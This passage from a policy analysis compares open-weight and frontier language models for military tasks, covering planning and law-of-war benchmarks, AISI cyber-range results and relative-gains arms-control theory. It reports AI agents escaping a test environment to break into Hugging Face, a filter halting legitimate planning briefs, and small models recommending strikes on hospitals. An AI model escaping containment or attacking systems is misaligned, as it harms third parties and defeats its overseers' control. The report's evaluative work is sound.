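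A treaty that capped training runs at 10^25 operations would therefore allow both projects, and almost any defence ministry could afford to repeat them. Inspectors would also find it very hard to detect a run that fits on one workstation, so a ban on military fine-tuning would be impractical. But because these runs are so small, negotiators could let defence ministries keep adapting models without giving them a cover for frontier training.

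The comparison excludes the cost of training the base models, which Mistral and OpenAI had already paid for. It also excludes the cost of finding suitable documents, having officers check the tests and maintaining the finished system. For a large military, these would probably cost more than the chips.

### Planning from conflicting documents

In October 2026, Scale AI, the company behind Defense Llama, published a much harder test, *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026). It tests twenty models on mission analysis, the stage at which a military staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. For each of ten fictional crises, a model receives ten to twelve documents, such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. Some reports are unconfirmed, and some figures conflict. Even the shortest set of documents is more than twice as long as what TRACLM could read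 at once.

The model must write a brief of no more than 3,000 words. A grading model then checks the brief against requirements that planning experts wrote (1,257 across the ten crises). A perfect brief scores 1, and specific mistakes, such as treating an uncertain attribution as fact, reduce the score. The table shows selected results, including scores from a second grading model from a different company.

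| Model | Weights | Score | Score from second grader | Serious or lesser mistakes per brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | closed | 0.574 | 0.597 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | closed | 0.514 | 0.549 | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | open | 0.505 | 0.522 | 3.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | closed | 0.485 | 0.532 | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | open | 0.481 | 0.541 | 5.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | open | 0.434 | 0.441 | 3.9 |
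| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | open | 0.359 | 0.393 | 4.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | open | 0.302 | 0.341 | 4.5 |

The best open models did about as well as most of the best closed ones. GLM-5.3 scored slightly above GPT-6 Astra with one grader and slightly below it with the other. Each score is uncertain by about 0.08 either way, so models with similar scores cannot be ranked. The gap between Muse Spark and Gemma 4, a model small enough to run on a single powerful computer, is too large to be explained by this uncertainty.

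Open models compare better here than on the general indexes, where GLM-5.3 is far behind the leaders. But the two strongest open models here are Chinese, so the Pentagon would have to use something like Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose score is lower, though still within the margin of error of Astra's.

Nobody knows how these scores compare with what human planners would get. Muse Spark met 62% of the requirements, counting mistakes it avoided, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no briefs by human planners to score, because a planning team takes a week or more to write one. Four trained planners graded a sample of the models' briefs, but their grades agreed only moderately. The grading model's grades agreed with theirs about as well as theirs agreed with one another.

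The models did best when a document stated the answer, meeting 58% of those requirements. They met 49% when they had to combine several facts and 33% when they had to infer something that no document stated. About 60% of their failures were omissions. In a crisis off Cuba, for instance, the documents name seven governments that had offered help, but one of Claude Opus 5's briefs mentions only "willing regional partners". An officer who had to contact those governments would need their names.

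Scale tested general models with a single prompt. A ministry could do better by fine-tuning a model on past plans or by having an agent check its draft against a list of a brief's required contents, which might catch many omissions. It is less clear that either would help much with inference, where EdgeRunner's method also offered little. A better base model seems to help more, since GPT-6 Astra scored 0.115 higher than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4. Raising the reasoning setting made no consistent difference.

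Scale has an interest in persuading armed forces that models can plan, and one of its investors is Meta, whose model ranked first. Scale has published the documents, requirements, briefs and grades, so outsiders can check the results. Its own Defense Llama is not among the twenty models tested.

The test also bears on the Pentagon's worry that a closed model may refuse in an emergency. Anthropic's content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's fifty briefs mid-sentence, including all five for one crisis. With an open-weight model, the engineers running it decide whether to add such a filter.

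### Tactical decisions and the law of war

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine models on 136 situations from conflicts since 1945, with the countries and places disguised. It graded the quality of each decision from 0 to 1 and measured how often the models' recommendations complied with the law of war when there was an opportunity to break it. The two middle columns give decision scores for fights between forces of similar strength and for fights in which one side outnumbered or outmatched the other by more than three to one.

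| Group | Evenly matched | Very uneven | Compliance with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three closed models | 0.89–0.95 | 0.69–0.76 | 85–92% |
| Three large open models | 0.83–0.88 | 0.51–0.60 | 76–82% |
| Three very small open models | 0.36–0.41 | 0.09–0.13 | 31–39% |

Openness mattered much less than size. The best large open model, DeepSeek-V3.2, did nearly as well as the weakest closed one in evenly matched fights, and its compliance rate was only three points lower. But the gap between large open and closed models widened in uneven fights, which made up half the sample. This fits the suspicion that open models are weakest on hard cases, where errors may do the most harm.

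The models small enough for a gaming laptop performed too badly for any commander to use them responsibly to choose targets. They sometimes recommended strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. When Li and colleagues compressed the models to four bits per weight to save memory, compliance fell to between 7.5% and 14.5%.

Other laptop models may still perform well, because these three have only three or four billion weights and nobody had fine-tuned them for military use. EdgeRunner 20B is several times larger, and OpenAI released its base model with most of the weights already compressed to about four bits, so compression need not ruin a model if the developer prepares for it. A WARBENCH score for EdgeRunner 20B would be far more informative than another test of doctrine, but nobody has published one.

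The larger models' scores also call for some caution. The graders, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were themselves among the models tested. Claude and GPT came first and second among the closed models, and DeepSeek came first among the large open ones. They may be the best models, but they may also have given higher marks to answers that resemble their own. The graders followed checklists written by experts in military law, who are better qualified to judge whether an attack is legal than whether it would work.

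### The evidence task by task

Public evidence about what open models can do for armed forces is patchy. The clearest signs of use or purchase are in document and intelligence work, but few good tests exist for it. There is one careful test of planning but no public record of results in service, although American officials have tried Defense Llama on classified networks. Translation is among the most plausible uses, but there seems to be no published test of it on military material.

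The table gives the best public evidence for each task. "Fielded" means a military organisation used an open model for its own work, "procured" means it bought one, and "requested" means it asked for bids. "Tested" means researchers published results, and "advertised" means only the supplier's claim is available.

| Task | Best evidence | Details | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document work | Fielded | TRAC's analysts summarised documents with T0 on classified networks in 2022, according to Ruiz and Sell | How often the summaries were wrong |
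| Translation | Requested | A PLA unit sought a DeepSeek system for translation and other tasks in August 2025 | Whether it arrived, and how accurate it is |
| Intelligence triage | Procured | The Chinese supplier TRS names two PLA universities as customers for its intelligence model | Whether analysts rely on it outside teaching and research |
| Maintenance | Advertised | FitzGerald and colleagues claim it as a use but were still preparing the tests | Whether the advice is correct |
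| Medicine | Tested | EdgeRunner 20B tied with GPT-5 at two settings and lost at the third | Whether it helps a medic treat a patient |
| Planning | Tested | GLM-5.3 scored 0.505 and the best closed model 0.574, as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found | How human staffs would score, and how much adaptation would add |
| Coding | Tested on civilian work | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 90.6 and the American model Beam 80.1 on a test of command-line work | How well they handle old or classified military software |

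## Military tasks that may need a frontier model

A model that summarises a report slightly worse than the best one is still useful. A model that gets most of the way into an enemy's network and then stalls may achieve nothing, and may also have alerted the enemy. Tasks of this kind are the main reason to doubt that adapted open-weight models are enough. A task is frontier-only if the best closed models can do it well enough to matter and open-weight models cannot, even after engineers have adapted them. Any of three features can make it so:

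- The task has a threshold. Below a certain level of ability the attempt fails, and partial success is worth little.
- An opponent adapts. The standard rises whenever the other side improves its defences, software or tactics.
- There is a prize for getting there first. Most of the benefit goes to whoever succeeds first, so a model that can do the same thing six months later is worth much less.

If a task requires a fixed level of capability, open models are excluded only until one of them reaches it. An opponent who keeps adapting can raise the required level as fast as open models approach it. Where the advantage goes to whoever has a capability first, open models can catch up and still be too late. The required level matters less where failed attempts do little harm, because a team can run a weak model many times and use an attempt that works.

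Breaking into a well-defended network has all of these features, whereas translating an intercepted letter usually has none. A partial break-in is worth little, defenders repair what they find, and a flaw is useful only until somebody fixes it. Governments and companies have also done most of their relevant public testing on cyber work.

### The 32-step attack test

AISI's tests include cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*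 reports that a later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the test on the open-weight model Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports its scores and those of Z.ai's earlier open model GLM-5.2.

| Model | Weights | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
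|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | closed | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | closed | not given | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | not given | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 11 | none reported |
| Kimi K3 | open | 17 | 1 |

The later version of Mythos Preview was probably better than the first. The difference between three successes and six could be due to chance, because ten attempts are few, but the later version also finished a second range 3 times in 10, and the first version never finished it.

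The Last Ones is an easy target by military standards. It has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody has given it access.

### How far open models trail on cyber

AISI published its first estimate of the cyber lag in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It covers two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A data analyst might manage the easiest tasks, while the hardest need ten years' experience. AISI then found closed models with about the same success rate and counted the months between release dates. It made a similar comparison on its cyber ranges, with up to 100 million tokens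 per run.

The result was a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The 4-to-7-month range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier, so V4-Pro must have trailed the frontier by more than seven months there.

AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from February, before that jump. AISI also treats the range results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few ranges. It says its findings support no conclusions about abilities other than cyber. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so a military that adapted one well might find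 the lag somewhat shorter.

Other estimates fall in roughly the same range. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber skill as equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, around four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. But Barry found that GLM-5.3 only matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

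| Source | Open model | Basis of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | more than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's cyber tests | 4 months |
| NIST, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | NIST's assessment | about 4 months |
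| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months |

Most of these cyber lags are longer than the general lag of three to four months, but this is weak evidence that open models are especially bad at cyber work. The general and cyber figures come from different tests, which may explain most of the difference. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in cyber work than in overall ability, where it matched a closed model six months older.

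### Catching up with Mythos Preview

Open models have since made at least part of the April jump. UK AISI and CAISI's tests of Kimi K3 included ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser. In July the leading American models reached the most serious level on 20 of the 41, while Kimi K3 reached it on none. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the model as significantly below the frontier.

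Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 the next month. In Anthropic's tests on the same benchmark, it produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, as Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. On a harder set of 100 tasks, it fully succeeded in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had failed at all of them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, conclude that abilities like those of Mythos Preview are now available in an open model. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in warning about open ones, but these results also show that its own lead was short.

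By then Mythos Preview was no longer the best closed model. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a different test.

Some of GLM-5.3's success at finding flaws may also come from memory. Irregular found that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Memory would help much less against a military system whose code has never been public than against widely published software.

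### Zero Energy and OpenAI's Critical rating

On 1 December 2026 AISI reported results on a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a research company's network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. This is the clearest public example of a threshold below which even a capable model is no use for a task.

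AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the cyber range, and a model solved it the first time the range was used, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post gives just over five hours for the newer model, which may be the time for its fastest run.

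AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and thinks that bigger budgets, better software around the model or human guidance could improve them. But the test was easier than a real attack because no human team watched the network, AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections for technical reasons, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the results are not evidence that a model could evade "a capable security operations team", which a well-run military network has.

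In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. In the 2025 version of the framework, a model can reach that level by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement, but the Zero Energy result fits it.

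OpenAI also said it would limit the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. AISI had disabled the safeguards for its tests, so an ordinary customer of GPT-6 Astra would not get the performance AISI measured. A defence ministry that wants this ability from a closed model needs OpenAI's approval, and presumably the American government's.

### What defenders have used

NATO has obtained access of this kind. On 17 November 2026 OpenAI announced that it was giving the alliance tools from Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, according to The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity*. NATO's communications agency uses them to review software, investigate suspicious activity, and test and fix flaws. Tucker's (2026) article is headlined *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, but OpenAI promises only "advanced" models in *Strengthening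 NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

OpenAI says NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens a run, that is enough for 3,000 attempts at The Last Ones a month. This volume suggests serious use, although 300 billion is a peak and a model reads a lot of text when it works through a large body of software.

The reasons officials and OpenAI give for NATO's access to OpenAI's cyber defense models match two features of a frontier-only task, an adversary who adapts and an advantage for whoever acts first. In Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*, Dylan Browne, the head of the NATO agency, says the models let defenders "stay ahead of adversaries". Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, wants NATO to fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. Anthropic used the same reasoning when it gave selected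 defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

NATO's choice is good evidence that a military organisation wants closed frontier models for cyber defence, but weaker evidence that it needs them. OpenAI published no comparison with an open model, and Browne says NATO will evaluate competing products. The results OpenAI reports from European agencies are also weaker evidence of need. In one review of 27 software projects, maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. The reviewers had used several frontier models, and the result doesn't show how many of the same flaws an open model would have found.

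There is also evidence that open models can be good enough. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models online. According to The Decoder, open models helped Hugging Face fend off the attack, though it took considerable effort. Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the software company Neo4j, says in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that Hugging Face used them because it could not access sufficiently capable frontier models.

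A defender may manage with a weaker model than the attacker's because the defender controls the network and can disconnect machines or change passwords. But OpenAI's agents had already broken in, so the case shows that open models can help contain an attack, but not that they can prevent one. It also supports the argument for open weights as a fallback, since Hugging Face needed help immediately and already had a model it could use.

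Open models have also done well on live networks. The security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open models to win a three-month competition to find flaws in the networks of government agencies, banks and other businesses, as Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*. Tenzai's own software and staff presumably contributed a good deal, but that doesn't weaken the case for adaptation, since a ministry would also build software around its model.

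Mistral claims strong cyber results for Large 4, an open-weight model that would interest European ministries unwilling to use Chinese weights. The claim needs independent testing, partly because Large 4 scores well below Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis' general index.

### Long autonomous operations

Long operations tend to have thresholds because errors accumulate. Suppose an operation has 32 equally hard steps and a single mistake ends the attempt. A model that gets each step right 98.4% of the time will finish about 6 attempts in 10 (0.984^32 ≈ 0.60), while one that gets each step right 93.1% of the time will finish about 1 in 10. A difference of about five percentage points per step therefore produces a sixfold difference in completed attempts, which is also the difference between the later Mythos Preview and Kimi K3. This is only an illustration, because real models can recover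 from some mistakes and real steps vary in difficulty.

If failure does no harm, the weaker model can try again. Ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, would produce at least one success about 65% of the time. Price would be no obstacle, since AISI estimates a full run on its ranges costs $46 with GLM-5.2. But an attack on a guarded network or a mission by unmanned vehicles may allow only one attempt.

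Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that open models sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. He bases this on AISI's finding that open models lag further behind on cyber ranges than on short tasks. AISI is more cautious, since it cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks cyber skill or because it cannot keep a long plan going.

The gap may also be closing. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* finds Kimi K3 substantially more reliable over long operations than earlier open models, though the model had no verified successes on Irregular's hardest set.

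All of this evidence comes from operations on computer networks. Almost no public evidence covers other long military operations. The PLA's request for a DeepSeek system to control a group of unmanned vehicles shows interest, but no published result shows how well any language model does this. Where jamming cuts the data link, a frontier model too large for the vehicles to carry would help either side only as a source of training data for smaller models.

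### Weapons science and AI research

There is even less public evidence on weapons-related science. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and had since exceeded it by up to 60%. Given how far open models usually lag behind the frontier, they have probably passed the baseline too, so answering expert questions is unlikely to remain something only frontier models can do. But answering questions is only a small part of developing a weapon. Engineers also need simulations, materials, test sites and classified data, and no public test measures how much a better language model speeds up the whole programme.

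The PLA's requests suggest that it is experimenting with modest models. The laboratory that wanted to study electromagnetic and infrared signatures asked for two models far from the frontier. McFaul and Bresnick describe another request, from July 2025, for a server to simulate a "demonstration and verification system", which they think could be useful for modelling weapons. Neither request shows that a model contributed to a weapon. A major weapon takes years to develop, so being a few months behind the frontier should matter less here than in cyber work, unless a frontier model can do something no open model can do at all.

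Of these tasks, AI research has the strongest case for a first-mover advantage. If a model can substantially speed up the development of its successor, a state with the better model may pull further ahead while others catch up with the old one. No published test compares open and closed models on military AI research. The nearest evidence in AISI's work is an estimate, based on METR's data, that the length of software tasks frontier models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. This measures how fast frontier models are improving, but not how much AI research depends on having the newest one.

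This ability would be more useful to a state that planned to cheat on a restraint agreement than to one that kept it, because a state that complied could not train the better model that the research was meant to produce.

### Telling a lasting gap from a delay

Whether The Last Ones still requires a frontier model depends on how reliable the model has to be. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, little more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and by then open models could complete the attack once in ten attempts. Neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 came near six in ten. An intelligence service might regard the gap as closed if it can try repeatedly, but a commander with only one chance would not.

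The cyber results suggest a rough division of tasks:

| Task | Feature that matters most | Public evidence on open models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in a fixed version of public software | Threshold | GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview after about four months |
| Attacking a weakly defended network | Threshold | Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts after about three months |
| Attacking a hardened network with no human defenders | Threshold | AISI has reported results only for OpenAI's closed models |
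| Attacking a network whose defenders use frontier models | Adapting opponent | No controlled public comparison |
| Finding a flaw before an adversary does | Prize for being first | Tenzai's contest win, but no test against a state |

Open-weight models became able to do the first two tasks within months, and the third may follow. If the lag of four to seven months reported by AISI still holds, an open model should solve Zero Energy between about January and April 2027, counting from September 2026. A much longer delay would suggest that GPT-6 Astra had crossed a threshold that open developers find unusually hard to reach. The last two tasks could continue to require a frontier model for as long as frontier models keep improving, because the standard for those tasks rises with them.

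Most existing lag figures use a fixed target, so they cannot show whether the gap between open and closed models is lasting or only a delay. AISI could test this by keeping two copies of a cyber range, one as it stood when a closed model first solved it and another that human defenders continually improve with the best model available. Every few months it would run the best adapted open model against both and count any attempt the defenders caught as a failure. It would keep the software private so that the model could not rely on memorized solutions. If the open model passed the old copy but kept failing the improved one, the gap would be lasting. If it soon passed both, a ministry would face a delay and could decide whether to wait. Wargames could test planning or unmanned vehicles the same way, with an opponent whose model improves over time.

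A restraint agreement that stopped near-frontier as well as frontier training might keep Zero Energy permanently beyond open models, unless adaptation alone could close the gap. Attackers would also get no better models, so defenders with access to the best existing model could keep searching their software until the model found few new flaws, and the attackers' advantage would shrink. States that the model's owner refused to serve would have to do the same work with a weaker model and would miss some of the flaws.

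## Whether military value depends on being ahead

People who think armed forces only need a good enough model tend to reason from tasks like translation, where a rival's better model does no harm. Pentagon officials who describe AI as a race reason from tasks like network defence, where a rival's better model can do harm. Armed forces do both kinds of work, so the dispute is largely about how much weight to give each.

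### A value with two terms

Political scientists had a similar argument in the late 1980s and early 1990s, about why states turn down agreements that would benefit them. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that no authority stands above states to protect them, so each must worry that a partner who gains more will become a stronger enemy. He wrote a state's utility from a deal as its own payoff, minus the partner's extra gain multiplied by a coefficient k, the state's sensitivity to gaps:

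utility = own payoff − k × (partner's payoff − own payoff)

*Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) works through a case in which a state expects to gain 25 units from a deal and its partner to gain 60. The state's utility is its own gain minus k times the 35-unit gap, where k is the weight it gives to its partner gaining more. If k is 0.7, the utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, and the state should just about accept. If k is 1, the utility is −10 and it should refuse. The state's answer changes when k passes 25/35, or about 0.71.

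The same idea can describe what a language model is worth to a state:

value = s × own capability + k × (own capability − rival's capability)

Here s is the value to the state of what one more point of capability lets it do, and k is the value of one more point of lead. Someone who believes in sufficiency thinks s falls almost to zero once a model does its job, and that k is small. Someone who believes in relative advantage thinks k is large. Fixed weights are crude, because the point that takes a model over a threshold is worth far more than the one before it, but they are good enough to show which agreements each of them could accept.

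### Stopping alone and stopping together

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 15 points a year, so a lag of four months comes to about 5 points. Epoch AI measured the gap at 8 points for early 2026, so 5 may be too low, but it will do for an example.

Suppose a rival's best closed model scores 160. A state that trains its own models has reached 155, level with the best open-weight model. If the rival and the state continue at their usual pace, their models will score 190 and 185 in two years. The state is considering stopping its training and using open-weight models instead. Its loss from stopping is the military value it would have if it kept training, minus the value it would have if it stopped.

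| After two years | State's best model | Rival's best model | Gap | Loss compared with training on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state stops alone and rivals publish | 185 | 190 | 5 | 0 |
| The state stops alone and rivals keep their models closed | 155 | 190 | 35 | 30s + 30k |
| Everyone stops | 155 | 160 | 5 | 30s |

If rivals keep publishing their models, the state downloads what it would otherwise have trained and saves the cost of training. If they keep their new models closed, the gap grows by 30 points, almost four times the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If everyone stops training new models, the gap stays at 5 points and the loss no longer depends on k.

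What a ministry can tolerate then depends on the weights. Suppose three ministries would each give up 10 units of value to save money and lower the risk of an AI disaster. One wants models mainly for desk work, another mainly fears its rival, and the third wants models for ambitious tasks that none can do yet.

| Ministry | s | k | Loss if it stops alone and rivals stay closed | Loss if everyone stops |
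|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk work | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6 | 3 |
| Fear of a rival | 0.1 | 0.9 | 30 | 3 |
| Ambitious tasks | 0.9 | 0.1 | 30 | 27 |

The desk-work ministry can accept stopping alone or a mutual halt, but the ambitious ministry can't accept either. The fearful ministry should refuse to stop alone but accept a mutual halt if it trusts the rival to comply. The weights and the limit of 10 are invented, but for any positive k, a mutual halt is less damaging than stopping alone against closed rivals.

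If officials who talk about staying ahead mainly fear falling behind, they may be easier to persuade to forgo frontier training than a ministry that wants a model to find every serious flaw in its own software.

The two kinds of stop also leave the fearful ministry with the same open-weight model, which scores 155. Its network defenders face attackers with a model at 160 in one case and 190 in the other. A study that tested only the ministry's model could not establish whether that model was sufficient, because that depends partly on what the rival has.

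### What decides the weight on the lead

Grieco thought k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, was always above zero, even between allies, but varied between relationships. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern about relative gains to the constraints they face, where earlier work had mostly traced it to their preferences. In his model, a state that gains more today can use the difference against its partner tomorrow if fighting would do it little enough harm to be a real option. Otherwise, the partner can care mainly about its own gains.

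On this account, k for an American lead should be high for China and low for France, which has little reason to fear an American attack. France's worry about losing access to American models belongs in the first term, because it concerns what France can do with AI at all.

The number of rivals may also matter. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) argued that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less when there are more. With many competitors, a state that refuses every deal in which a partner gains more can fall behind those that accept. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal replied with another proof that did not rely on the disputed assumptions.

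Snidal's result is only partly reassuring here, because the United States and China dominate frontier training. That is close to his two-state case, in which he agrees that relative gains are a problem. But he adds that they matter much less if the two states would not otherwise be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. A government that thought frontier training was dangerous enough to itself might prefer to stop as long as the other side did, which would weaken the dilemma.

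The Open University's *China and the USA* concludes that states that care only about relative capability will agree only to changes that keep their relative positions. This rules out many agreements on trade or military budgets, but a mutual halt to frontier training is one of the few agreements such states would accept.

### Nuclear sufficiency

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case in which being ahead may stop mattering. Once a country can absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker, it has assured retaliation, and many scholars think additional weapons add little. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that forces beyond what this requires add no security, signal offensive intent and invite countermeasures.

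The idea that a state can have enough weapons without matching its rival is almost as old as the arms race. Its early supporters liked to say that "you can't blow a man's brains out twice". They argued that if 500 hydrogen bombs could devastate the Soviet Union, it hardly mattered whether the Soviets had 5,000. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) dismisses this argument as a facile way to keep defence spending down.

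Ten years later it became official American policy, at least in name. The National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969) set out what President Nixon meant by having enough:

1. The United States should be highly confident that it could strike back after an all-out surprise attack, and so deter one.
2. The Soviet Union should have no incentive to strike first in a crisis.
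3. The Soviet Union should not be able to cause significantly more deaths and industrial damage than it would itself suffer.
4. American defences should limit the damage from small attacks or accidental launches.

The third criterion compares the two sides, so Nixon's definition of enough depended partly on the gap between them, although the word "significantly" allowed a modest one. In *The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency*, part of his 1971 foreign policy report, Nixon wrote that small numerical advantages had little military relevance and that seeking large ones would start a pointless race. The Soviets then had 1,440 land-based intercontinental missiles to America's 1,054, while the Americans led in submarine missiles by 656 to 350, according to Time's *Nixon's World*. Nixon also warned that better technology could shift the balance even if the numbers stayed constant.

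The choice of the word "sufficiency" was partly political. Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, explains in Arms Control Wonk's *Sufficiency* (2013) that the Soviets would never negotiate on the basis of American superiority, and that American hawks would not agree to give it up. The word was meant to satisfy both. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, said it meant nothing beyond being "a good word to use in a speech". Officials had also considered trying to regain dominance, but the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of National Security Council Meeting* record doubts that the United States could recapture a five-to-one lead. Nixon's doctrine is therefore weak evidence that American leaders had stopped wanting superiority, since they may have settled for sufficiency partly because they could not regain superiority.

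The distinction that matters most for AI is between a race that both sides stay in and one that a single side abandons. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's chief foreign policy adviser, drew it in 1979, when he told the Senate that he regretted asking reporters in July 1974, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" He said that the race becomes futile if both sides maintain the balance, but that if the United States drops out alone, a younger group of Soviet leaders will eventually work out what to do with superiority (reprinted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2024). An American arsenal that was sufficient in the first case might not be in the second.

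Scholars still disagree about whether nuclear superiority helps. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, studied 52 pairs of opponents in nuclear crises and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. But *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory* reports that Logan reworked the models and found that superiority was not a significant factor. The Stimson Center also objects that each crisis depended on particular people and accidents, so 52 of them cannot reveal a general law. Kroenig's finding rests on few cases and changes with the measure of superiority, so it is too fragile to overturn the older view.

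Kroenig also asks why the United States built such a large arsenal if a modest force that could survive an attack was enough, a question recorded in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on his later book. The arsenal's size shows that American leaders believed superiority was useful, though they could have been wrong. Their belief still matters to anyone designing an AI agreement, because governments may keep paying for a lead long after scholars have told them it is worthless.

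### Whether AI has a plateau

Extra warheads eventually add little because their task stays the same. A city does not become harder to destroy when the enemy builds more missiles, and no defence can reliably protect one from a large attack. This limit no longer applies when the task changes to one the enemy can make harder. In 1983 a presidential commission on American missile forces (its report is also excerpted by the National Institute for Public Policy) wanted weapons that could destroy hardened silos and command bunkers, because Soviet weapons could already threaten American silos and bunkers. A force with more than enough weapons to destroy cities did not meet that requirement.

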